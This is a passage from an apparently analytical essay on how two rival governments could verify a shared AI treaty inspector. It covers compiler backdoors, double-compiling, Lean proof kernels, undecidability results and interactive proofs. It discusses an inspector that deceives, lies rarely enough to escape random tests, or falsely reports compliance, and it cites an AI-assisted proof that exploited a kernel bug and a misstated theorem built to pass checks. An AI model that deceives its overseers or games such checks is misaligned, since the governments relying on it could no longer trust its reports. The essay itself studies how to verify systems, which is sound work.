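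Suppose that two checkers pass each system, and that the system has a 99% chance of being sound if both checkers are sound, 90% if only one is, and 20% if neither is. If x is the chance that each checker is sound, the chance that the system is sound is

0.99x² + 1.8x(1 − x) + 0.2(1 − x)².

Repeating this step level after level brings the figure to about 99%, compared with 67% for the single chain with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The influence of the end points also shrinks faster. After five levels, the inspector has a 96% chance of being sound even if every end point is corrupt.

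A second checker can help even where a single chain fails. Suppose a system is never sound when all of its checkers are unsound. In a single chain, this assumption drove the probability of soundness to zero. In a network where each system has two checkers, this does not happen as long as a system with one sound checker is more likely than not to be sound. If a system has a 99% chance of being sound when both checkers are sound, 90% when only one is, and 0% when neither is, the probability settles at about 99%, unless every end point is certain to be corrupt.

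In a network, people can also question the conditional probabilities. An estimate of one of these may depend on a further claim, such as that the people who measured it counted correctly, and that claim will need support too. Richard Fumerton thought that anyone worried about completing one endless chain of reasons should be "downright depressed" by infinitely many of them branching off. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that such a branch leads to the same equation as a claim with two supports, so the branching need not prevent a definite answer. But the calculation still needs figures for the new branches, and at any time some of those will be unchecked estimates.

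The governments' larger difficulty is finding enough separate checkers. Five levels with two checkers for every item require 62 checkers, 32 of them end points, and the favourable figures hold only if the checkers do not tend to fail together. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so many branches would probably depend on the same few factories.

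## The view that mechanical checking can replace most trust

If the two governments cannot find enough separate checkers, they can try to leave less for people to check. Advocates of mechanical checking want to shrink a system's trusted base, the part that its guarantees rely on but do not cover, until it is small, public and simple enough for anyone to examine. Machines would check everything else by rebuilding programs from their source code or going through proofs line by line. The chain of checks would still end at the trusted base, but each government could examine that base itself instead of taking its rival's word for it.

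### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, which the machine runs. To check whether a program is safe, an engineer normally reads the source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's (1984) Turing Award lecture, showed that reading the source may not be enough.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version can compile the source of the next. An executable can therefore contain something that is no longer in the source. Thompson gives the harmless example of a symbol for a special character. A programmer first has to write down which number the symbol stands for. After that, the source can define the symbol in terms of itself, because the executable already contains the number and passes it on to every later version.

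A deliberate flaw can persist in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret extra password whenever it translated the Unix operating system's login program. He also made it add both alterations whenever it translated a clean copy of its own source. He could then delete the alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, and rebuilding the compiler from its source would reproduce the flaw.

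Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, dates the code to June 1975 at the latest. He expected it to be complicated, but it was 99 lines and a short script. One other group at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked, installed the altered compiler. They noticed a problem only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. They eventually got rid of the flaw, though Thompson says they did so without finding out what it was.

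Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", however closely you read the source. He warned that flaws in lower layers, down to a processor's microcode, would be even harder to detect. He also suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of such flaws. If he was right, engineers from both states who read the test software line by line would still have to trust whoever made their compiler, and mechanical checking would achieve rather little.

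### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect such a flaw, which he developed in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have translated itself from its published source, and the check has three steps:

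1. Translate the published source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its machine code looks quite different from the suspect's, because a different compiler produced it, but it should do the same job, because it comes from the same source.
2. Translate the published source again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler came from its source, the two files will be identical, because compilers that do the same job have translated the same text. The files will differ if the suspect contains a hidden flaw, because it took no part in making the other file and could not pass the flaw on. Wheeler assumes that two different compilers produce different machine code, which is why the method translates twice, but he complains that people keep accusing him of assuming the opposite.

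Wheeler's demonstrations show that the method works but is fiddly. In the first, on a small compiler called tcc, the files did not match. After a long search, he traced the difference to two innocent causes, a mistake in how tcc handled certain numbers and two bytes that it never set. After he corrected them, the files were identical. He then tested two compilers written by another researcher, one sound and one deliberately corrupted. Only the sound one passed, and the differences between the files for the corrupted one pointed to the login program. Finally, he applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, with a compiler from Intel as the second. He had to build a fresh copy of GCC because the Linux distribution he used had not recorded enough information for anyone to rebuild its own copy exactly.

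The tcc episode shows that a mismatch does not prove sabotage. If either government treated a mismatch as proof, it might wrongly accuse its rival because of two stray bytes.

Wheeler calls the second compiler "trusted", but he requires only justified confidence that it contains nothing that would affect the result when it translates this particular source. The second compiler may be slow, expensive or even malicious in other ways. It must also handle the language as the source requires, and the suspect compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. As Cox points out, nobody needs to know beforehand which compiler is more suspicious. If the files match, either both compilers are clean or both have the same flaw.

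Suppose each compiler has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that would affect the result. Both would be flawed only 0.25% of the time, and even then the files would match only if the flaws matched too. A match therefore lowers the chance that the suspect compiler is flawed from 5% to less than 0.3%.

The method suits rivals unusually well. Each government can choose its second compiler after the other side has handed over the suspect one, or write its own and keep it secret. Each could then stop checking at something it trusts but the other would reject, and the two could still agree about the same file. Decades of arms-control talks have reportedly not achieved as much for chips.

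However, a match would let them agree only that the executable corresponds to its source, and someone must still read the source to learn whether it is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that people discovered in 2016 was quietly adding code to users' programs to report on how they ran. His method would not normally detect something like that, because the maker had put it openly in the compiler's source.

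### Starting from 357 bytes

Bootstrappable builds are another way to deal with Thompson's compiler. Instead of starting from a large executable that somebody else made, people start with a program so small that they can read its machine code. They use it to build a slightly more capable program from source, and carry on until they have a modern compiler. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, announced that they could trace more than 22,000 packages back to a seed of 357 bytes. Written in hexadecimal, the seed is 714 digits, about half a printed page, and it does little more than turn such digits into machine code.

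The figure understates the trusted base. The seed needs a processor and a running operating system, and the Guix developers also used a much larger program to direct the build. A flaw written openly into the source at a later stage would also survive the build, so people would have to read all of that source. Cox remarks that even when source code is public, almost nobody checks that the executables they receive match it.

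Jeremiah Orians objected on a mailing list that double-compiling works only if the second compiler is trustworthy or shares no flaw with the first, whereas bootstrapping produces compilers people can trust. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that suitable second compilers can be found and that a bootstrapped compiler makes an excellent one. Combining the two methods seems the right way to settle the disagreement. A government could bootstrap a slow, plain compiler of its own and use it to check the fast one that both sides want to run. A 2026 paper revisited Thompson's problem for a Linux distribution.

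Neither method checks the chips themselves. Wheeler says people could in principle compare a chip with its design, as they compare an executable with its source, but they lack a good test of whether the two are equal. Many chip designers may not know what is supposed to be on the chip, because the firms that license components to them forbid it. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor that a single employee at a chip factory could have produced. Wheeler has some hope for X-ray methods that map a finished chip without destroying it. Until those are practical, a government can repeat a build on chips from different factories, so that a saboteur would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

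Wheeler does not think any of this abolishes trust, and he calls it a waste of time to complain that people trust one another. Thompson's compiler worried him because nobody had a practical way to verify what they trusted. This is a fair reply to Thompson's moral, because people can reasonably use code they did not write if a saboteur would have had to corrupt every tool that anyone might later use to check it.

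### Proofs that a small program can check

A program may correspond exactly to its source code and still do the wrong thing. Proof checking goes further, since it can show that a program meets a stated requirement or that a theorem is true. Wheeler used one program to find a formal proof that his method works and another to check that proof.

Most mathematicians write proofs for readers who can fill in the gaps. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the proof must contain every step in a formal language, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules. Computer scientists call the principle behind this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began building a proof-checking system in the late 1960s. It requires a proof assistant to write out its proofs in enough detail for a small independent program to check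 them, ideally one that a sceptic could read or rewrite.

With this division of labour, nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a brilliant mathematician, a crank or an AI system with unknown motives.

On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released AI proofs of hundreds of mathematical results, including the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would do. The conjecture's proof came with a Lean version. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans apparently still understood almost none of the proofs. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found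 the paper proving it impossible to read without help from an AI.

Hardwig thought that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. On that day nobody seems to have had the evidence, in the sense of having followed the argument. But a mathematician who ran the kernel had an excellent reason to believe the theorem, even without a view on whether OpenAI's model was competent or honest.

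### What a reader of the proof still trusts

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, exploited such a bug, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the bug.

According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), people can now run a proof through Lean's official kernel and four others. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche that would let a contradiction through. But a compiler bug could still make con-leche go wrong, so the developers made another version in a different programming language, with a different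 compiler.

The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so the developers are partly relying on the old kernel to justify trust in the new one. This is the kind of circularity Sextus described. Having two kernels makes the circularity less serious, because a false theorem would now have to be accepted by both, and a bug in one need not be a bug in the other. The consistency proof also assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so some assumption like this will always remain.

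The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out what people still trust after the strictest check, which runs several kernels and isolates the proof from the rest of the machine. Lean's notes on the checking tool add the operating system and the hardware. In short, a reader of the Unique Games proof who has run this check still trusts that:

- Lean's logic is sound;
- no bug affects all the kernels at once;
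- the checking tool works and keeps the untrusted code isolated;
- the operating system and the hardware behave as they should;
- the formal statement means what people take it to mean.

Checking a proof with different kernels and on different machines can reduce most of these risks. The last risk, the specification gap, is different because Lean can verify that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended to prove.

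Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example of a theorem misstated in Lean. Someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement and whoever wrote it would eventually wonder why.

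A misstatement that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately constructed one from Goldbach's conjecture, which implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis used this kind of subtraction in place of an exact equation, so that 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. The proof was valid, but the statement it proved was not Goldbach's conjecture. When he tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, 3 and 3 gave the right sum for only one of them.

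Readers therefore need to examine the statement, which can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of an important class of mathematical objects. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought that by far the best evidence for them was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. That is decent evidence against honest mistakes, since most of them would have made the theorem false, but it is poor evidence against someone like Karazoupis, who picks a wrong statement because it is easy to prove.

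Readers also have to check which statement the Lean code contains. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have been misled. To check the Unique Games proof, someone must compare its formal statement with the conjecture, including the definition of an efficient algorithm. Experts can make this comparison without understanding the proof, which is the main advantage of mechanical checking.

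Some proofs are also too large for just anyone to check. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, it asked Xena's author to look at it, and his computer ran out of memory. He could run the check only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so he was checking the company's work on a computer the company had provided. This was harmless in his case, but two rival governments would each want their own machine. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and concedes that Lean's present way of using external kernels does not scale to projects that large.

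### Two older objections

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that formal proofs could give people confidence in programs. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which it survives colleagues reading the proof, looking for mistakes, simplifying it and using the theorem in their own work. Proofs about programs would not get this attention, because they are long, dull and of interest for only one program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also thought that a precise statement of what a real system should do would be about as long and untidy as the system itself.

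The first part of this now looks weak. A kernel's accuracy does not decline over a long proof, and a kernel checked the Unique Games proof before experts had read much of it. OpenAI's release also allows a rough comparison. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean versions could have problems, and Xena reports that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three such papers. Tired readers miss sign errors that a kernel would reject.

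De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's point about statements has held up better. People trust Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions, because human experts went through it carefully, which is the social process they described. Machine checking still depends on that process, but it has greatly reduced the amount of material that people need to review. In the classification proof, the 5,600 lines of crucial definitions sit within more than 250,000 lines of supporting code. This reduces the work only if somebody actually reads those definitions, which are about one line in forty-five.

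James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish how a program would behave on an abstract machine that obeys a set of axioms. But people run programs on physical machines, and only observation can show whether a physical machine obeys the axioms. He concluded that no proof could guarantee what a running program will do.

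Fetzer was right about this, and the usual reply concedes it. A proof shows that a program will behave properly *if* certain assumptions hold, which tells engineers where to direct their tests. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof, publish a list of these assumptions. On some kinds of hardware, users need not trust the compiler, because a tool verifies its output. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that faults may remain in certain low-level code that people have reviewed by hand, including the code that starts the machine. A government that reads this list will know far better what it still has to trust.

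Fetzer's argument also applies to proof checking, since the kernel runs on a physical machine. Belief in the Unique Games theorem therefore rests partly on evidence that certain computers work. Few mathematicians will worry about this, because thousands of different computers can repeat the check and human readers of long proofs have never been especially reliable either.

### What carries over to a trained AI

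Much of the system around the AI inspector is ordinary software, and all these methods apply to it. Engineers could rebuild the programs that score the tests and send the reports, and could prove that the scoring program counts correctly. They could also compare two files to confirm that the system in use is the one they tested. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can also shrink the trusted base. Together, these methods could remove several of the two governments' original worries, including the worry that someone has planted a change in the software that records the scores.

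The inspector itself is a harder case. The behaviour of a trained AI depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The closest thing to its source code is the training program and the training data. A government could in principle repeat the training and compare the weights, as Wheeler compares executables. But this would be expensive, and Wheeler's method requires an identical result, while training on different hardware often produces slightly different weights.

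Even a perfect match would establish less about an AI inspector than about a compiler. Wheeler's method is valuable because programmers can read source code and work out what the program will do, but nobody can read a training set and work out how the resulting system will behave when it finds a hidden launcher. A match would still be useful, because it would show that nobody had tampered with the weights after training. But the inspector could have learned to deceive from data that both governments had approved.

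A proof that the inspector is honest would avoid this problem, since it would concern the weights and not where they came from. But a kernel can check only formal statements, and nobody has a formal statement of "honest". A system is honest if its reports match what it has worked out. To formalize that, someone would have to define what the reports mean, and define what the system has worked out in terms of its weights and the calculations it performs with them. Even with a good definition, theorems about what no general method can verify would still apply.

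The specification gap would be most dangerous here. Mathematicians agree about what Goldbach's conjecture says, so they can recognise a misstatement once somebody points it out, and they could also test the misstatement on the number 20, as Karazoupis did. The two governments would have no agreed meaning of "honest" to compare a formal definition with, and each would have a motive to propose a definition that a biased system could meet. The resulting proof might be valid without showing that the system is honest. In 2026 another paper revisited Thompson's problem for coding agents that modify themselves, where what people need to specify keeps changing.

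The Unique Games proof suggests the less direct approach of checking what an AI produces instead of the AI itself. Nobody had to establish that OpenAI's model was honest, because a small program could check the proof it produced. An AI inspector could likewise attach evidence to its reports. If it claimed that a state had declared 400 launchers and that the images showed 412, it could supply the declaration and the location of every launcher, and a short program could compare them. Engineers could also ask an AI to write a conventional program for reading the power records, with a proof that the program applies the agreed limit correctly, and then use that program without the AI.

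This works well for arithmetic and for rules that people can write down. It works less well for recognising a camouflaged launcher, which is a large part of why people use a trained system. A report that both states complied is also an empirical claim rather than a theorem. Once someone has defined what a launcher looks like, a program can verify that none appears in a given set of images, but it cannot verify that the satellites photographed the right forests or that the images are genuine. Only observation can establish these facts, as Fetzer argued about physical machines, and the governments would still depend on whoever did the observing.

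## The view that nothing now available can certify an advanced AI

Even if the two governments agreed on a formal definition of honesty, someone would still have to show that the AI inspector meets it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) describes a world where this is routine. No data centre there runs an AI program without a certificate of safety, and no DNA-synthesis machine operates without a proof. Pessimists think no existing method could supply such certificates for an advanced AI. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that certifying a system across open-ended conditions is "generally infeasible", even once people have settled what it should do.

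In its strongest form, the view holds that a checker simple enough for people to verify cannot follow everything an advanced AI might do, while one that could would be about as hard to verify as the AI itself. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worried for decades about who checks the checker, and theorems going back to the 1930s seem to limit what any checker can do.

### Yampolskiy's verifier theory

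In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) proposes that mathematicians study verifiers, as they already study proofs. A verifier is an agent that checks step by step that a proof's conclusion follows from the axioms. Yampolskiy extends the idea to anything that checks software, scientific theories or the behaviour of an AI.

He describes several kinds of verifier. A single mathematician is good at noticing that an argument looks weak but bad at catching every error. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. The mathematical community filters out some individual mistakes. A proof-checking program is more thorough and accurate than a person but worse at assessing the proof as a whole. He also includes hypothetical verifiers, such as an "oracle" that could answer questions no computer can and a superintelligent verifier for proofs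 by superintelligent AI.

Any real verifier can make mistakes, so it needs a verifier too. Yampolskiy lists two kinds that might end this regress. The first is an "axiomatically correct" verifier, whose results people accept without justification, as they accept an axiom, so relying on it still ends in unverified trust. The second is a self-verifier, which checks itself, but the fault that makes it wrong about other things may also make it wrong about itself. Yampolskiy thinks that in practice the chain typically ends with one human being, whose mind nobody can verify with present technology.

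He uses "unverifiability" to mean that nobody can ever be 100% certain that a proof, a program or an intelligent agent is correct. More checking only raises the probability that it is. He argues that since an AI can serve as a verifier, and nobody can fully verify a verifier, nobody can fully verify an AI.

This conclusion is true but weaker than it sounds. By this standard a pocket calculator is unverifiable, and so is Pythagoras' theorem, since everyone who checked the proof might have made a mistake. Yampolskiy thinks that probabilistic checking should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and he ends by saying that his own argument is probably correct but not guaranteed to be. A government that could be 99.99% sure of the inspector would be foolish to insist on certainty.

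He may also overestimate how much assurance money can buy. Extra checkers bring people close to certainty only if they contribute evidence of their own. Checkers who only vouch for one another can leave the probability unchanged, as in the loose chain, where it stayed at 67%. So the regress of verifiers does not show how much assurance the governments can get.

### Gödel's and Rice's theorems

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also bears on self-verifiers. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it has mechanical rules of proof and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

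Gödel's proof uses a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system did prove it, the system could also prove that the proof exists, and would contradict itself. So a consistent system cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true. The system can reproduce this reasoning and prove that if it is consistent, the sentence is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could combine the two proofs to prove the sentence, which a consistent system cannot do.

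An AI that reasoned entirely within such a system could not use it to prove that its own reasoning is consistent. This limitation matters little, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. Such a proof would therefore have been worthless as evidence that the AI's reasoning is consistent.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have a property of this kind, such as giving an answer to every question, and others lack it, then no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. He assumed that the programs may perform any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and that the checker must always reach a verdict and never be wrong.

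The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If someone had such a checker, they could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker exists.

A similar argument applies to safety. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever take some forbidden action. To find out whether a program Q stops, an engineer could write a new program that simulates Q harmlessly and takes the forbidden action once the simulation ends. The new program is unsafe only if Q stops, so a perfect safety checker could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

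### Why safety is harder to confirm than danger

Rice's theorem is about checkers that always reach a verdict. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what a gatekeeper can do if it may search without a time limit but must base any verdict on evidence a machine can check in finite time. Like Rice, he assumes that the programs have unlimited time and memory.

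For a rule of the form "never do this", he proves that the gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the program until it happens, but that no method can confirm every safe program without sometimes passing an unsafe one. For example, a program might search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and take the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture. For some other rules, such as a requirement that a program eventually answer every request, no method can confirm all the programs that comply or all those that don't.

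Real computers have limited memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them, but Pérez-Acle shows that this is of limited help. If programs may run for only a million steps, a checker can simply run each one for that long. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program could run the faster checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted before its time was up. Going through every state of a machine is also impractical, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

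He also measured how often the problem arises by chance. Of 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught all of them. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for the two governments, who worry that someone has designed the inspector to get past their checks.

### The regress of supervisors

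A June 2026 paper applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule that depends only on their behavior. It proves that if the rule makes at least one safe system unsafe but leaves another system's safety status unchanged, no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether the next rewrite will change its status. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same status after a rewrite is itself a property of a program's behavior.

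The paper then considers a tower of AI supervisors, each of which checks the one below. It assumes that every supervisor can perform any computation and modifies itself. It concludes that no finite tower can certify that the AI at the bottom will stay safe, because nobody supervises the top supervisor and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a supervisor will remain reliable. Adding another supervisor leaves the new top supervisor unchecked. The argument is close to a formal version of Agrippa's regress.

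The argument about towers goes further than Rice's theorem supports. A problem is undecidable if no single method answers every instance of it, but people may still be able to answer particular instances. For example, whether a program stops is undecidable in general, but anyone can see that a program that only prints one line will stop. The top supervisor might likewise be one of the systems that people can certify.

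The governments could also reject the assumptions. They could forbid the supervisor to modify itself, and compare files to check that it hadn't. A supervisor also doesn't need to be as capable as what it checks, at least when it has a proof to work from, since Lean's small kernel has checked proofs that almost no human understood. Without those assumptions, the result is only that a tower of supervisors does not certify its own top, which is true of every finite chain.

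### Accuracy and trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know", and *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. A system reasons at *human level* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

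The proof uses a program, D, that takes as input another program, P, and a record of the system's working. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, D runs P on this same input and returns a different answer from P's. Otherwise D stops at once. If the system is accurate, D must always stop, because it only runs programs that always stop.

But the system can never return that verdict. If it did, someone could give the peculiar program its own code and the record of the verdict. The program would then have to return an answer different from its own answer, which is impossible. People who assume the system is accurate can therefore prove something the system cannot report. Retraining the system to handle this case does not help, because someone can build a new peculiar program from the retrained system.

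An earlier version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), used "safe" for what the later version calls "accurate", which made the result sound more alarming than it is. The theorem allows a system to be both accurate and trusted, as long as it answers "don't know" to certain puzzles about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. An inspector with only this limitation would still be very useful to the two governments. The human proof also depends on the assumption that the system is accurate.

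The paper's definitions are more useful to the governments than its theorem. Accuracy is a fact about the system, while trust is a fact about the people who use it. A system may be accurate even though nobody has the tools to establish that, and people may trust an inaccurate system because their tests were incomplete. Panigrahy and Sharan take trust as given, whether it comes from proofs or tests, so their theorem leaves open whether people can have good grounds for that trust.

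### Programs built to be checked

The most important reply to the pessimists is that verifying an advanced AI doesn't require a method that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made this point against Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who had used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligent AI. No method can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof, and engineers can similarly prove things about a particular program.

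Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run any program as part of its own work, so predicting the machine would mean predicting every program. CSER answers that designers could build the machine not to run arbitrary programs. This is logically correct, but it would be a demanding restriction for present AI agents, which are useful partly because they write and run new programs. An inspector that reads satellite images has much less need to do so.

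A gatekeeper can also reject whatever it cannot certify. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the verifier does not have to be right about the programs it rejects.

The seL4 kernel shows what people can achieve when they design a program for proof. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. The developers of seL4 wrote about 8,700 lines of C, avoiding features of the language that make proofs difficult. In 2009 they completed a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires, whatever input it receives. They had to prove only one program correct, and could rewrite it wherever the proof got stuck.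 The guarantee still depends on their published assumptions, such as that the hardware works and the start-up code has no faults.

Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, is one of the people Yampolskiy quotes in support of unverifiability. Klein says that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". His own kernel suggests an exception. One theorem about seL4 is that a program running on it cannot change data it has no permission to change. The proof covers every program, including a deceitful AI, because the kernel blocks forbidden changes whether or not anyone predicted them.

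The governments could use such a kernel to restrict what the inspector can access and where it can send its reports. If the assumptions held, they could be confident that the inspector had not altered the stored images, whatever it had learned in training. They would still not know whether its report was true, because the inspector could falsely report compliance without any forbidden access.

### A weak verifier and a strong prover

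Another problem with the dilemma about the checker is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with Lean proofs. Splitting a very large number into its prime factors may be beyond any existing computer, but a laptop can check proposed factors in an instant by multiplying them.

Interactive proofs extend this to answers that nobody can check so directly. A weak verifier asks a series of random questions of a more powerful prover, who may be lying. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes that humans use them to check AI systems more capable than themselves.

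Carlson repeats a textbook example. A man tells a colour-blind woman that two wallets, which look the same to her, are different colours. She holds them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks him which is which. If the wallets were identical, he could only guess, and would be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds out of 20 would be less than one in a million. If he gets all 20 right, she has good reason to believe him, although she still cannot see the difference.

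The method also works for difficult mathematics. Suppose the prover claims to know how many solutions a huge logical formula has. The verifier uses random questions to replace this claim with a series of simpler ones, ending with one she can check herself. If the original claim was false, the prover will almost certainly have to keep lying until she catches him.

This weakens the argument from computational difficulty. Großmann points out that a standard task, checking a finite system against a rule about its behaviour over time, is "PSPACE-complete", meaning that it is among the hardest problems computers can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. But Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a weak verifier can check the answer to any problem of this kind by questioning a strong prover. The prover still has to solve the problem, so very hard cases remain out of reach, but the verifier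 does not have to assume that the prover is honest.

All of this requires a precisely stated claim. Carlson says that anyone using the method must choose a property of the AI and represent it exactly. One of Carlson's schemes assigns a prime number to each rule in the AI's control system and represents permitted behaviours as products of those primes, so that they can be distinguished from forbidden ones using number theory. But a trained network has no list of rules to number. Carlson also concedes that nobody can yet describe ethical rules precisely enough in general, and that until someone can, testing might make bad behaviour less likely but would not prove the AI safe.

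Carlson also suggests testing randomly chosen behaviours, as mathematicians use random tests to check whether a number is prime. The comparison is misleading because a dishonest AI may misbehave too rarely for random tests to catch it. Each round of a good primality test has at least a three-in-four chance of exposing a number that is not prime, so a few rounds are enough. But if the inspector lies in one case in a million, a thousand random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including a lie.

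Some of the governments' claims are precise enough to check. In principle, a government could use an interactive proof to confirm that the agreed weights produced a particular verdict from the agreed images, without repeating the whole calculation. It could also play the wallet game with pictures of its real and decoy launchers, to see whether the inspector can distinguish pictures that the government's own analysts cannot. But passing this test would show only that the inspector can tell the difference, not that it will report what it sees on the rival's territory.

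### How much of the view survives

The view is correct that there is no general guarantee, because Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about every program, and no future discovery will change that. This limit should not worry the governments much, since they have one system to certify and some say in how engineers build it.

It is also still true that present systems come with no guarantee, and this matters far more. The main reasons are that training produces the weights without regard to whether anyone can check them, and that nobody can express honesty as a condition on those weights. When the developers of seL4 could not prove a function correct, they could rewrite it, but nobody knows how to rewrite a network's weights to make a proof of honesty possible. The theorems are a lesser reason. Großmann collects results showing that even simple properties of neural networks can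 be very hard to verify, but notes that these results concern the worst case. A particular network might be much easier to verify.

The pessimists have not shown that an advanced AI could never be certified. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about formal verification, conjectures that more intelligent AI systems will be better at turning what they know into ordinary programs. If this is true of recognising launchers, the governments could have an AI write a proved program for that task as well as for reading power records. But a skill that people cannot put into words may be among the hardest to turn into a program. For now, governments that want to use a trained inspector must judge its honesty from other evidence, including its past behaviour.

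## Can a good record show that a source is reliable?

People choose plumbers and weather forecasts by their past performance, and the two governments could judge the AI inspector the same way. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert. But a spotless record can be strong evidence or none, depending on how people checked it.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

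The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts a case that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described in 2000. A driver called Roxanne has an accurate fuel gauge but no evidence that it is accurate. One day the gauge reads "full". She believes that it reads "full" and, because of the reading, that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right. She does the same on the following days, whatever the gauge reads, and eventually infers from this flawless record that the gauge is reliable.

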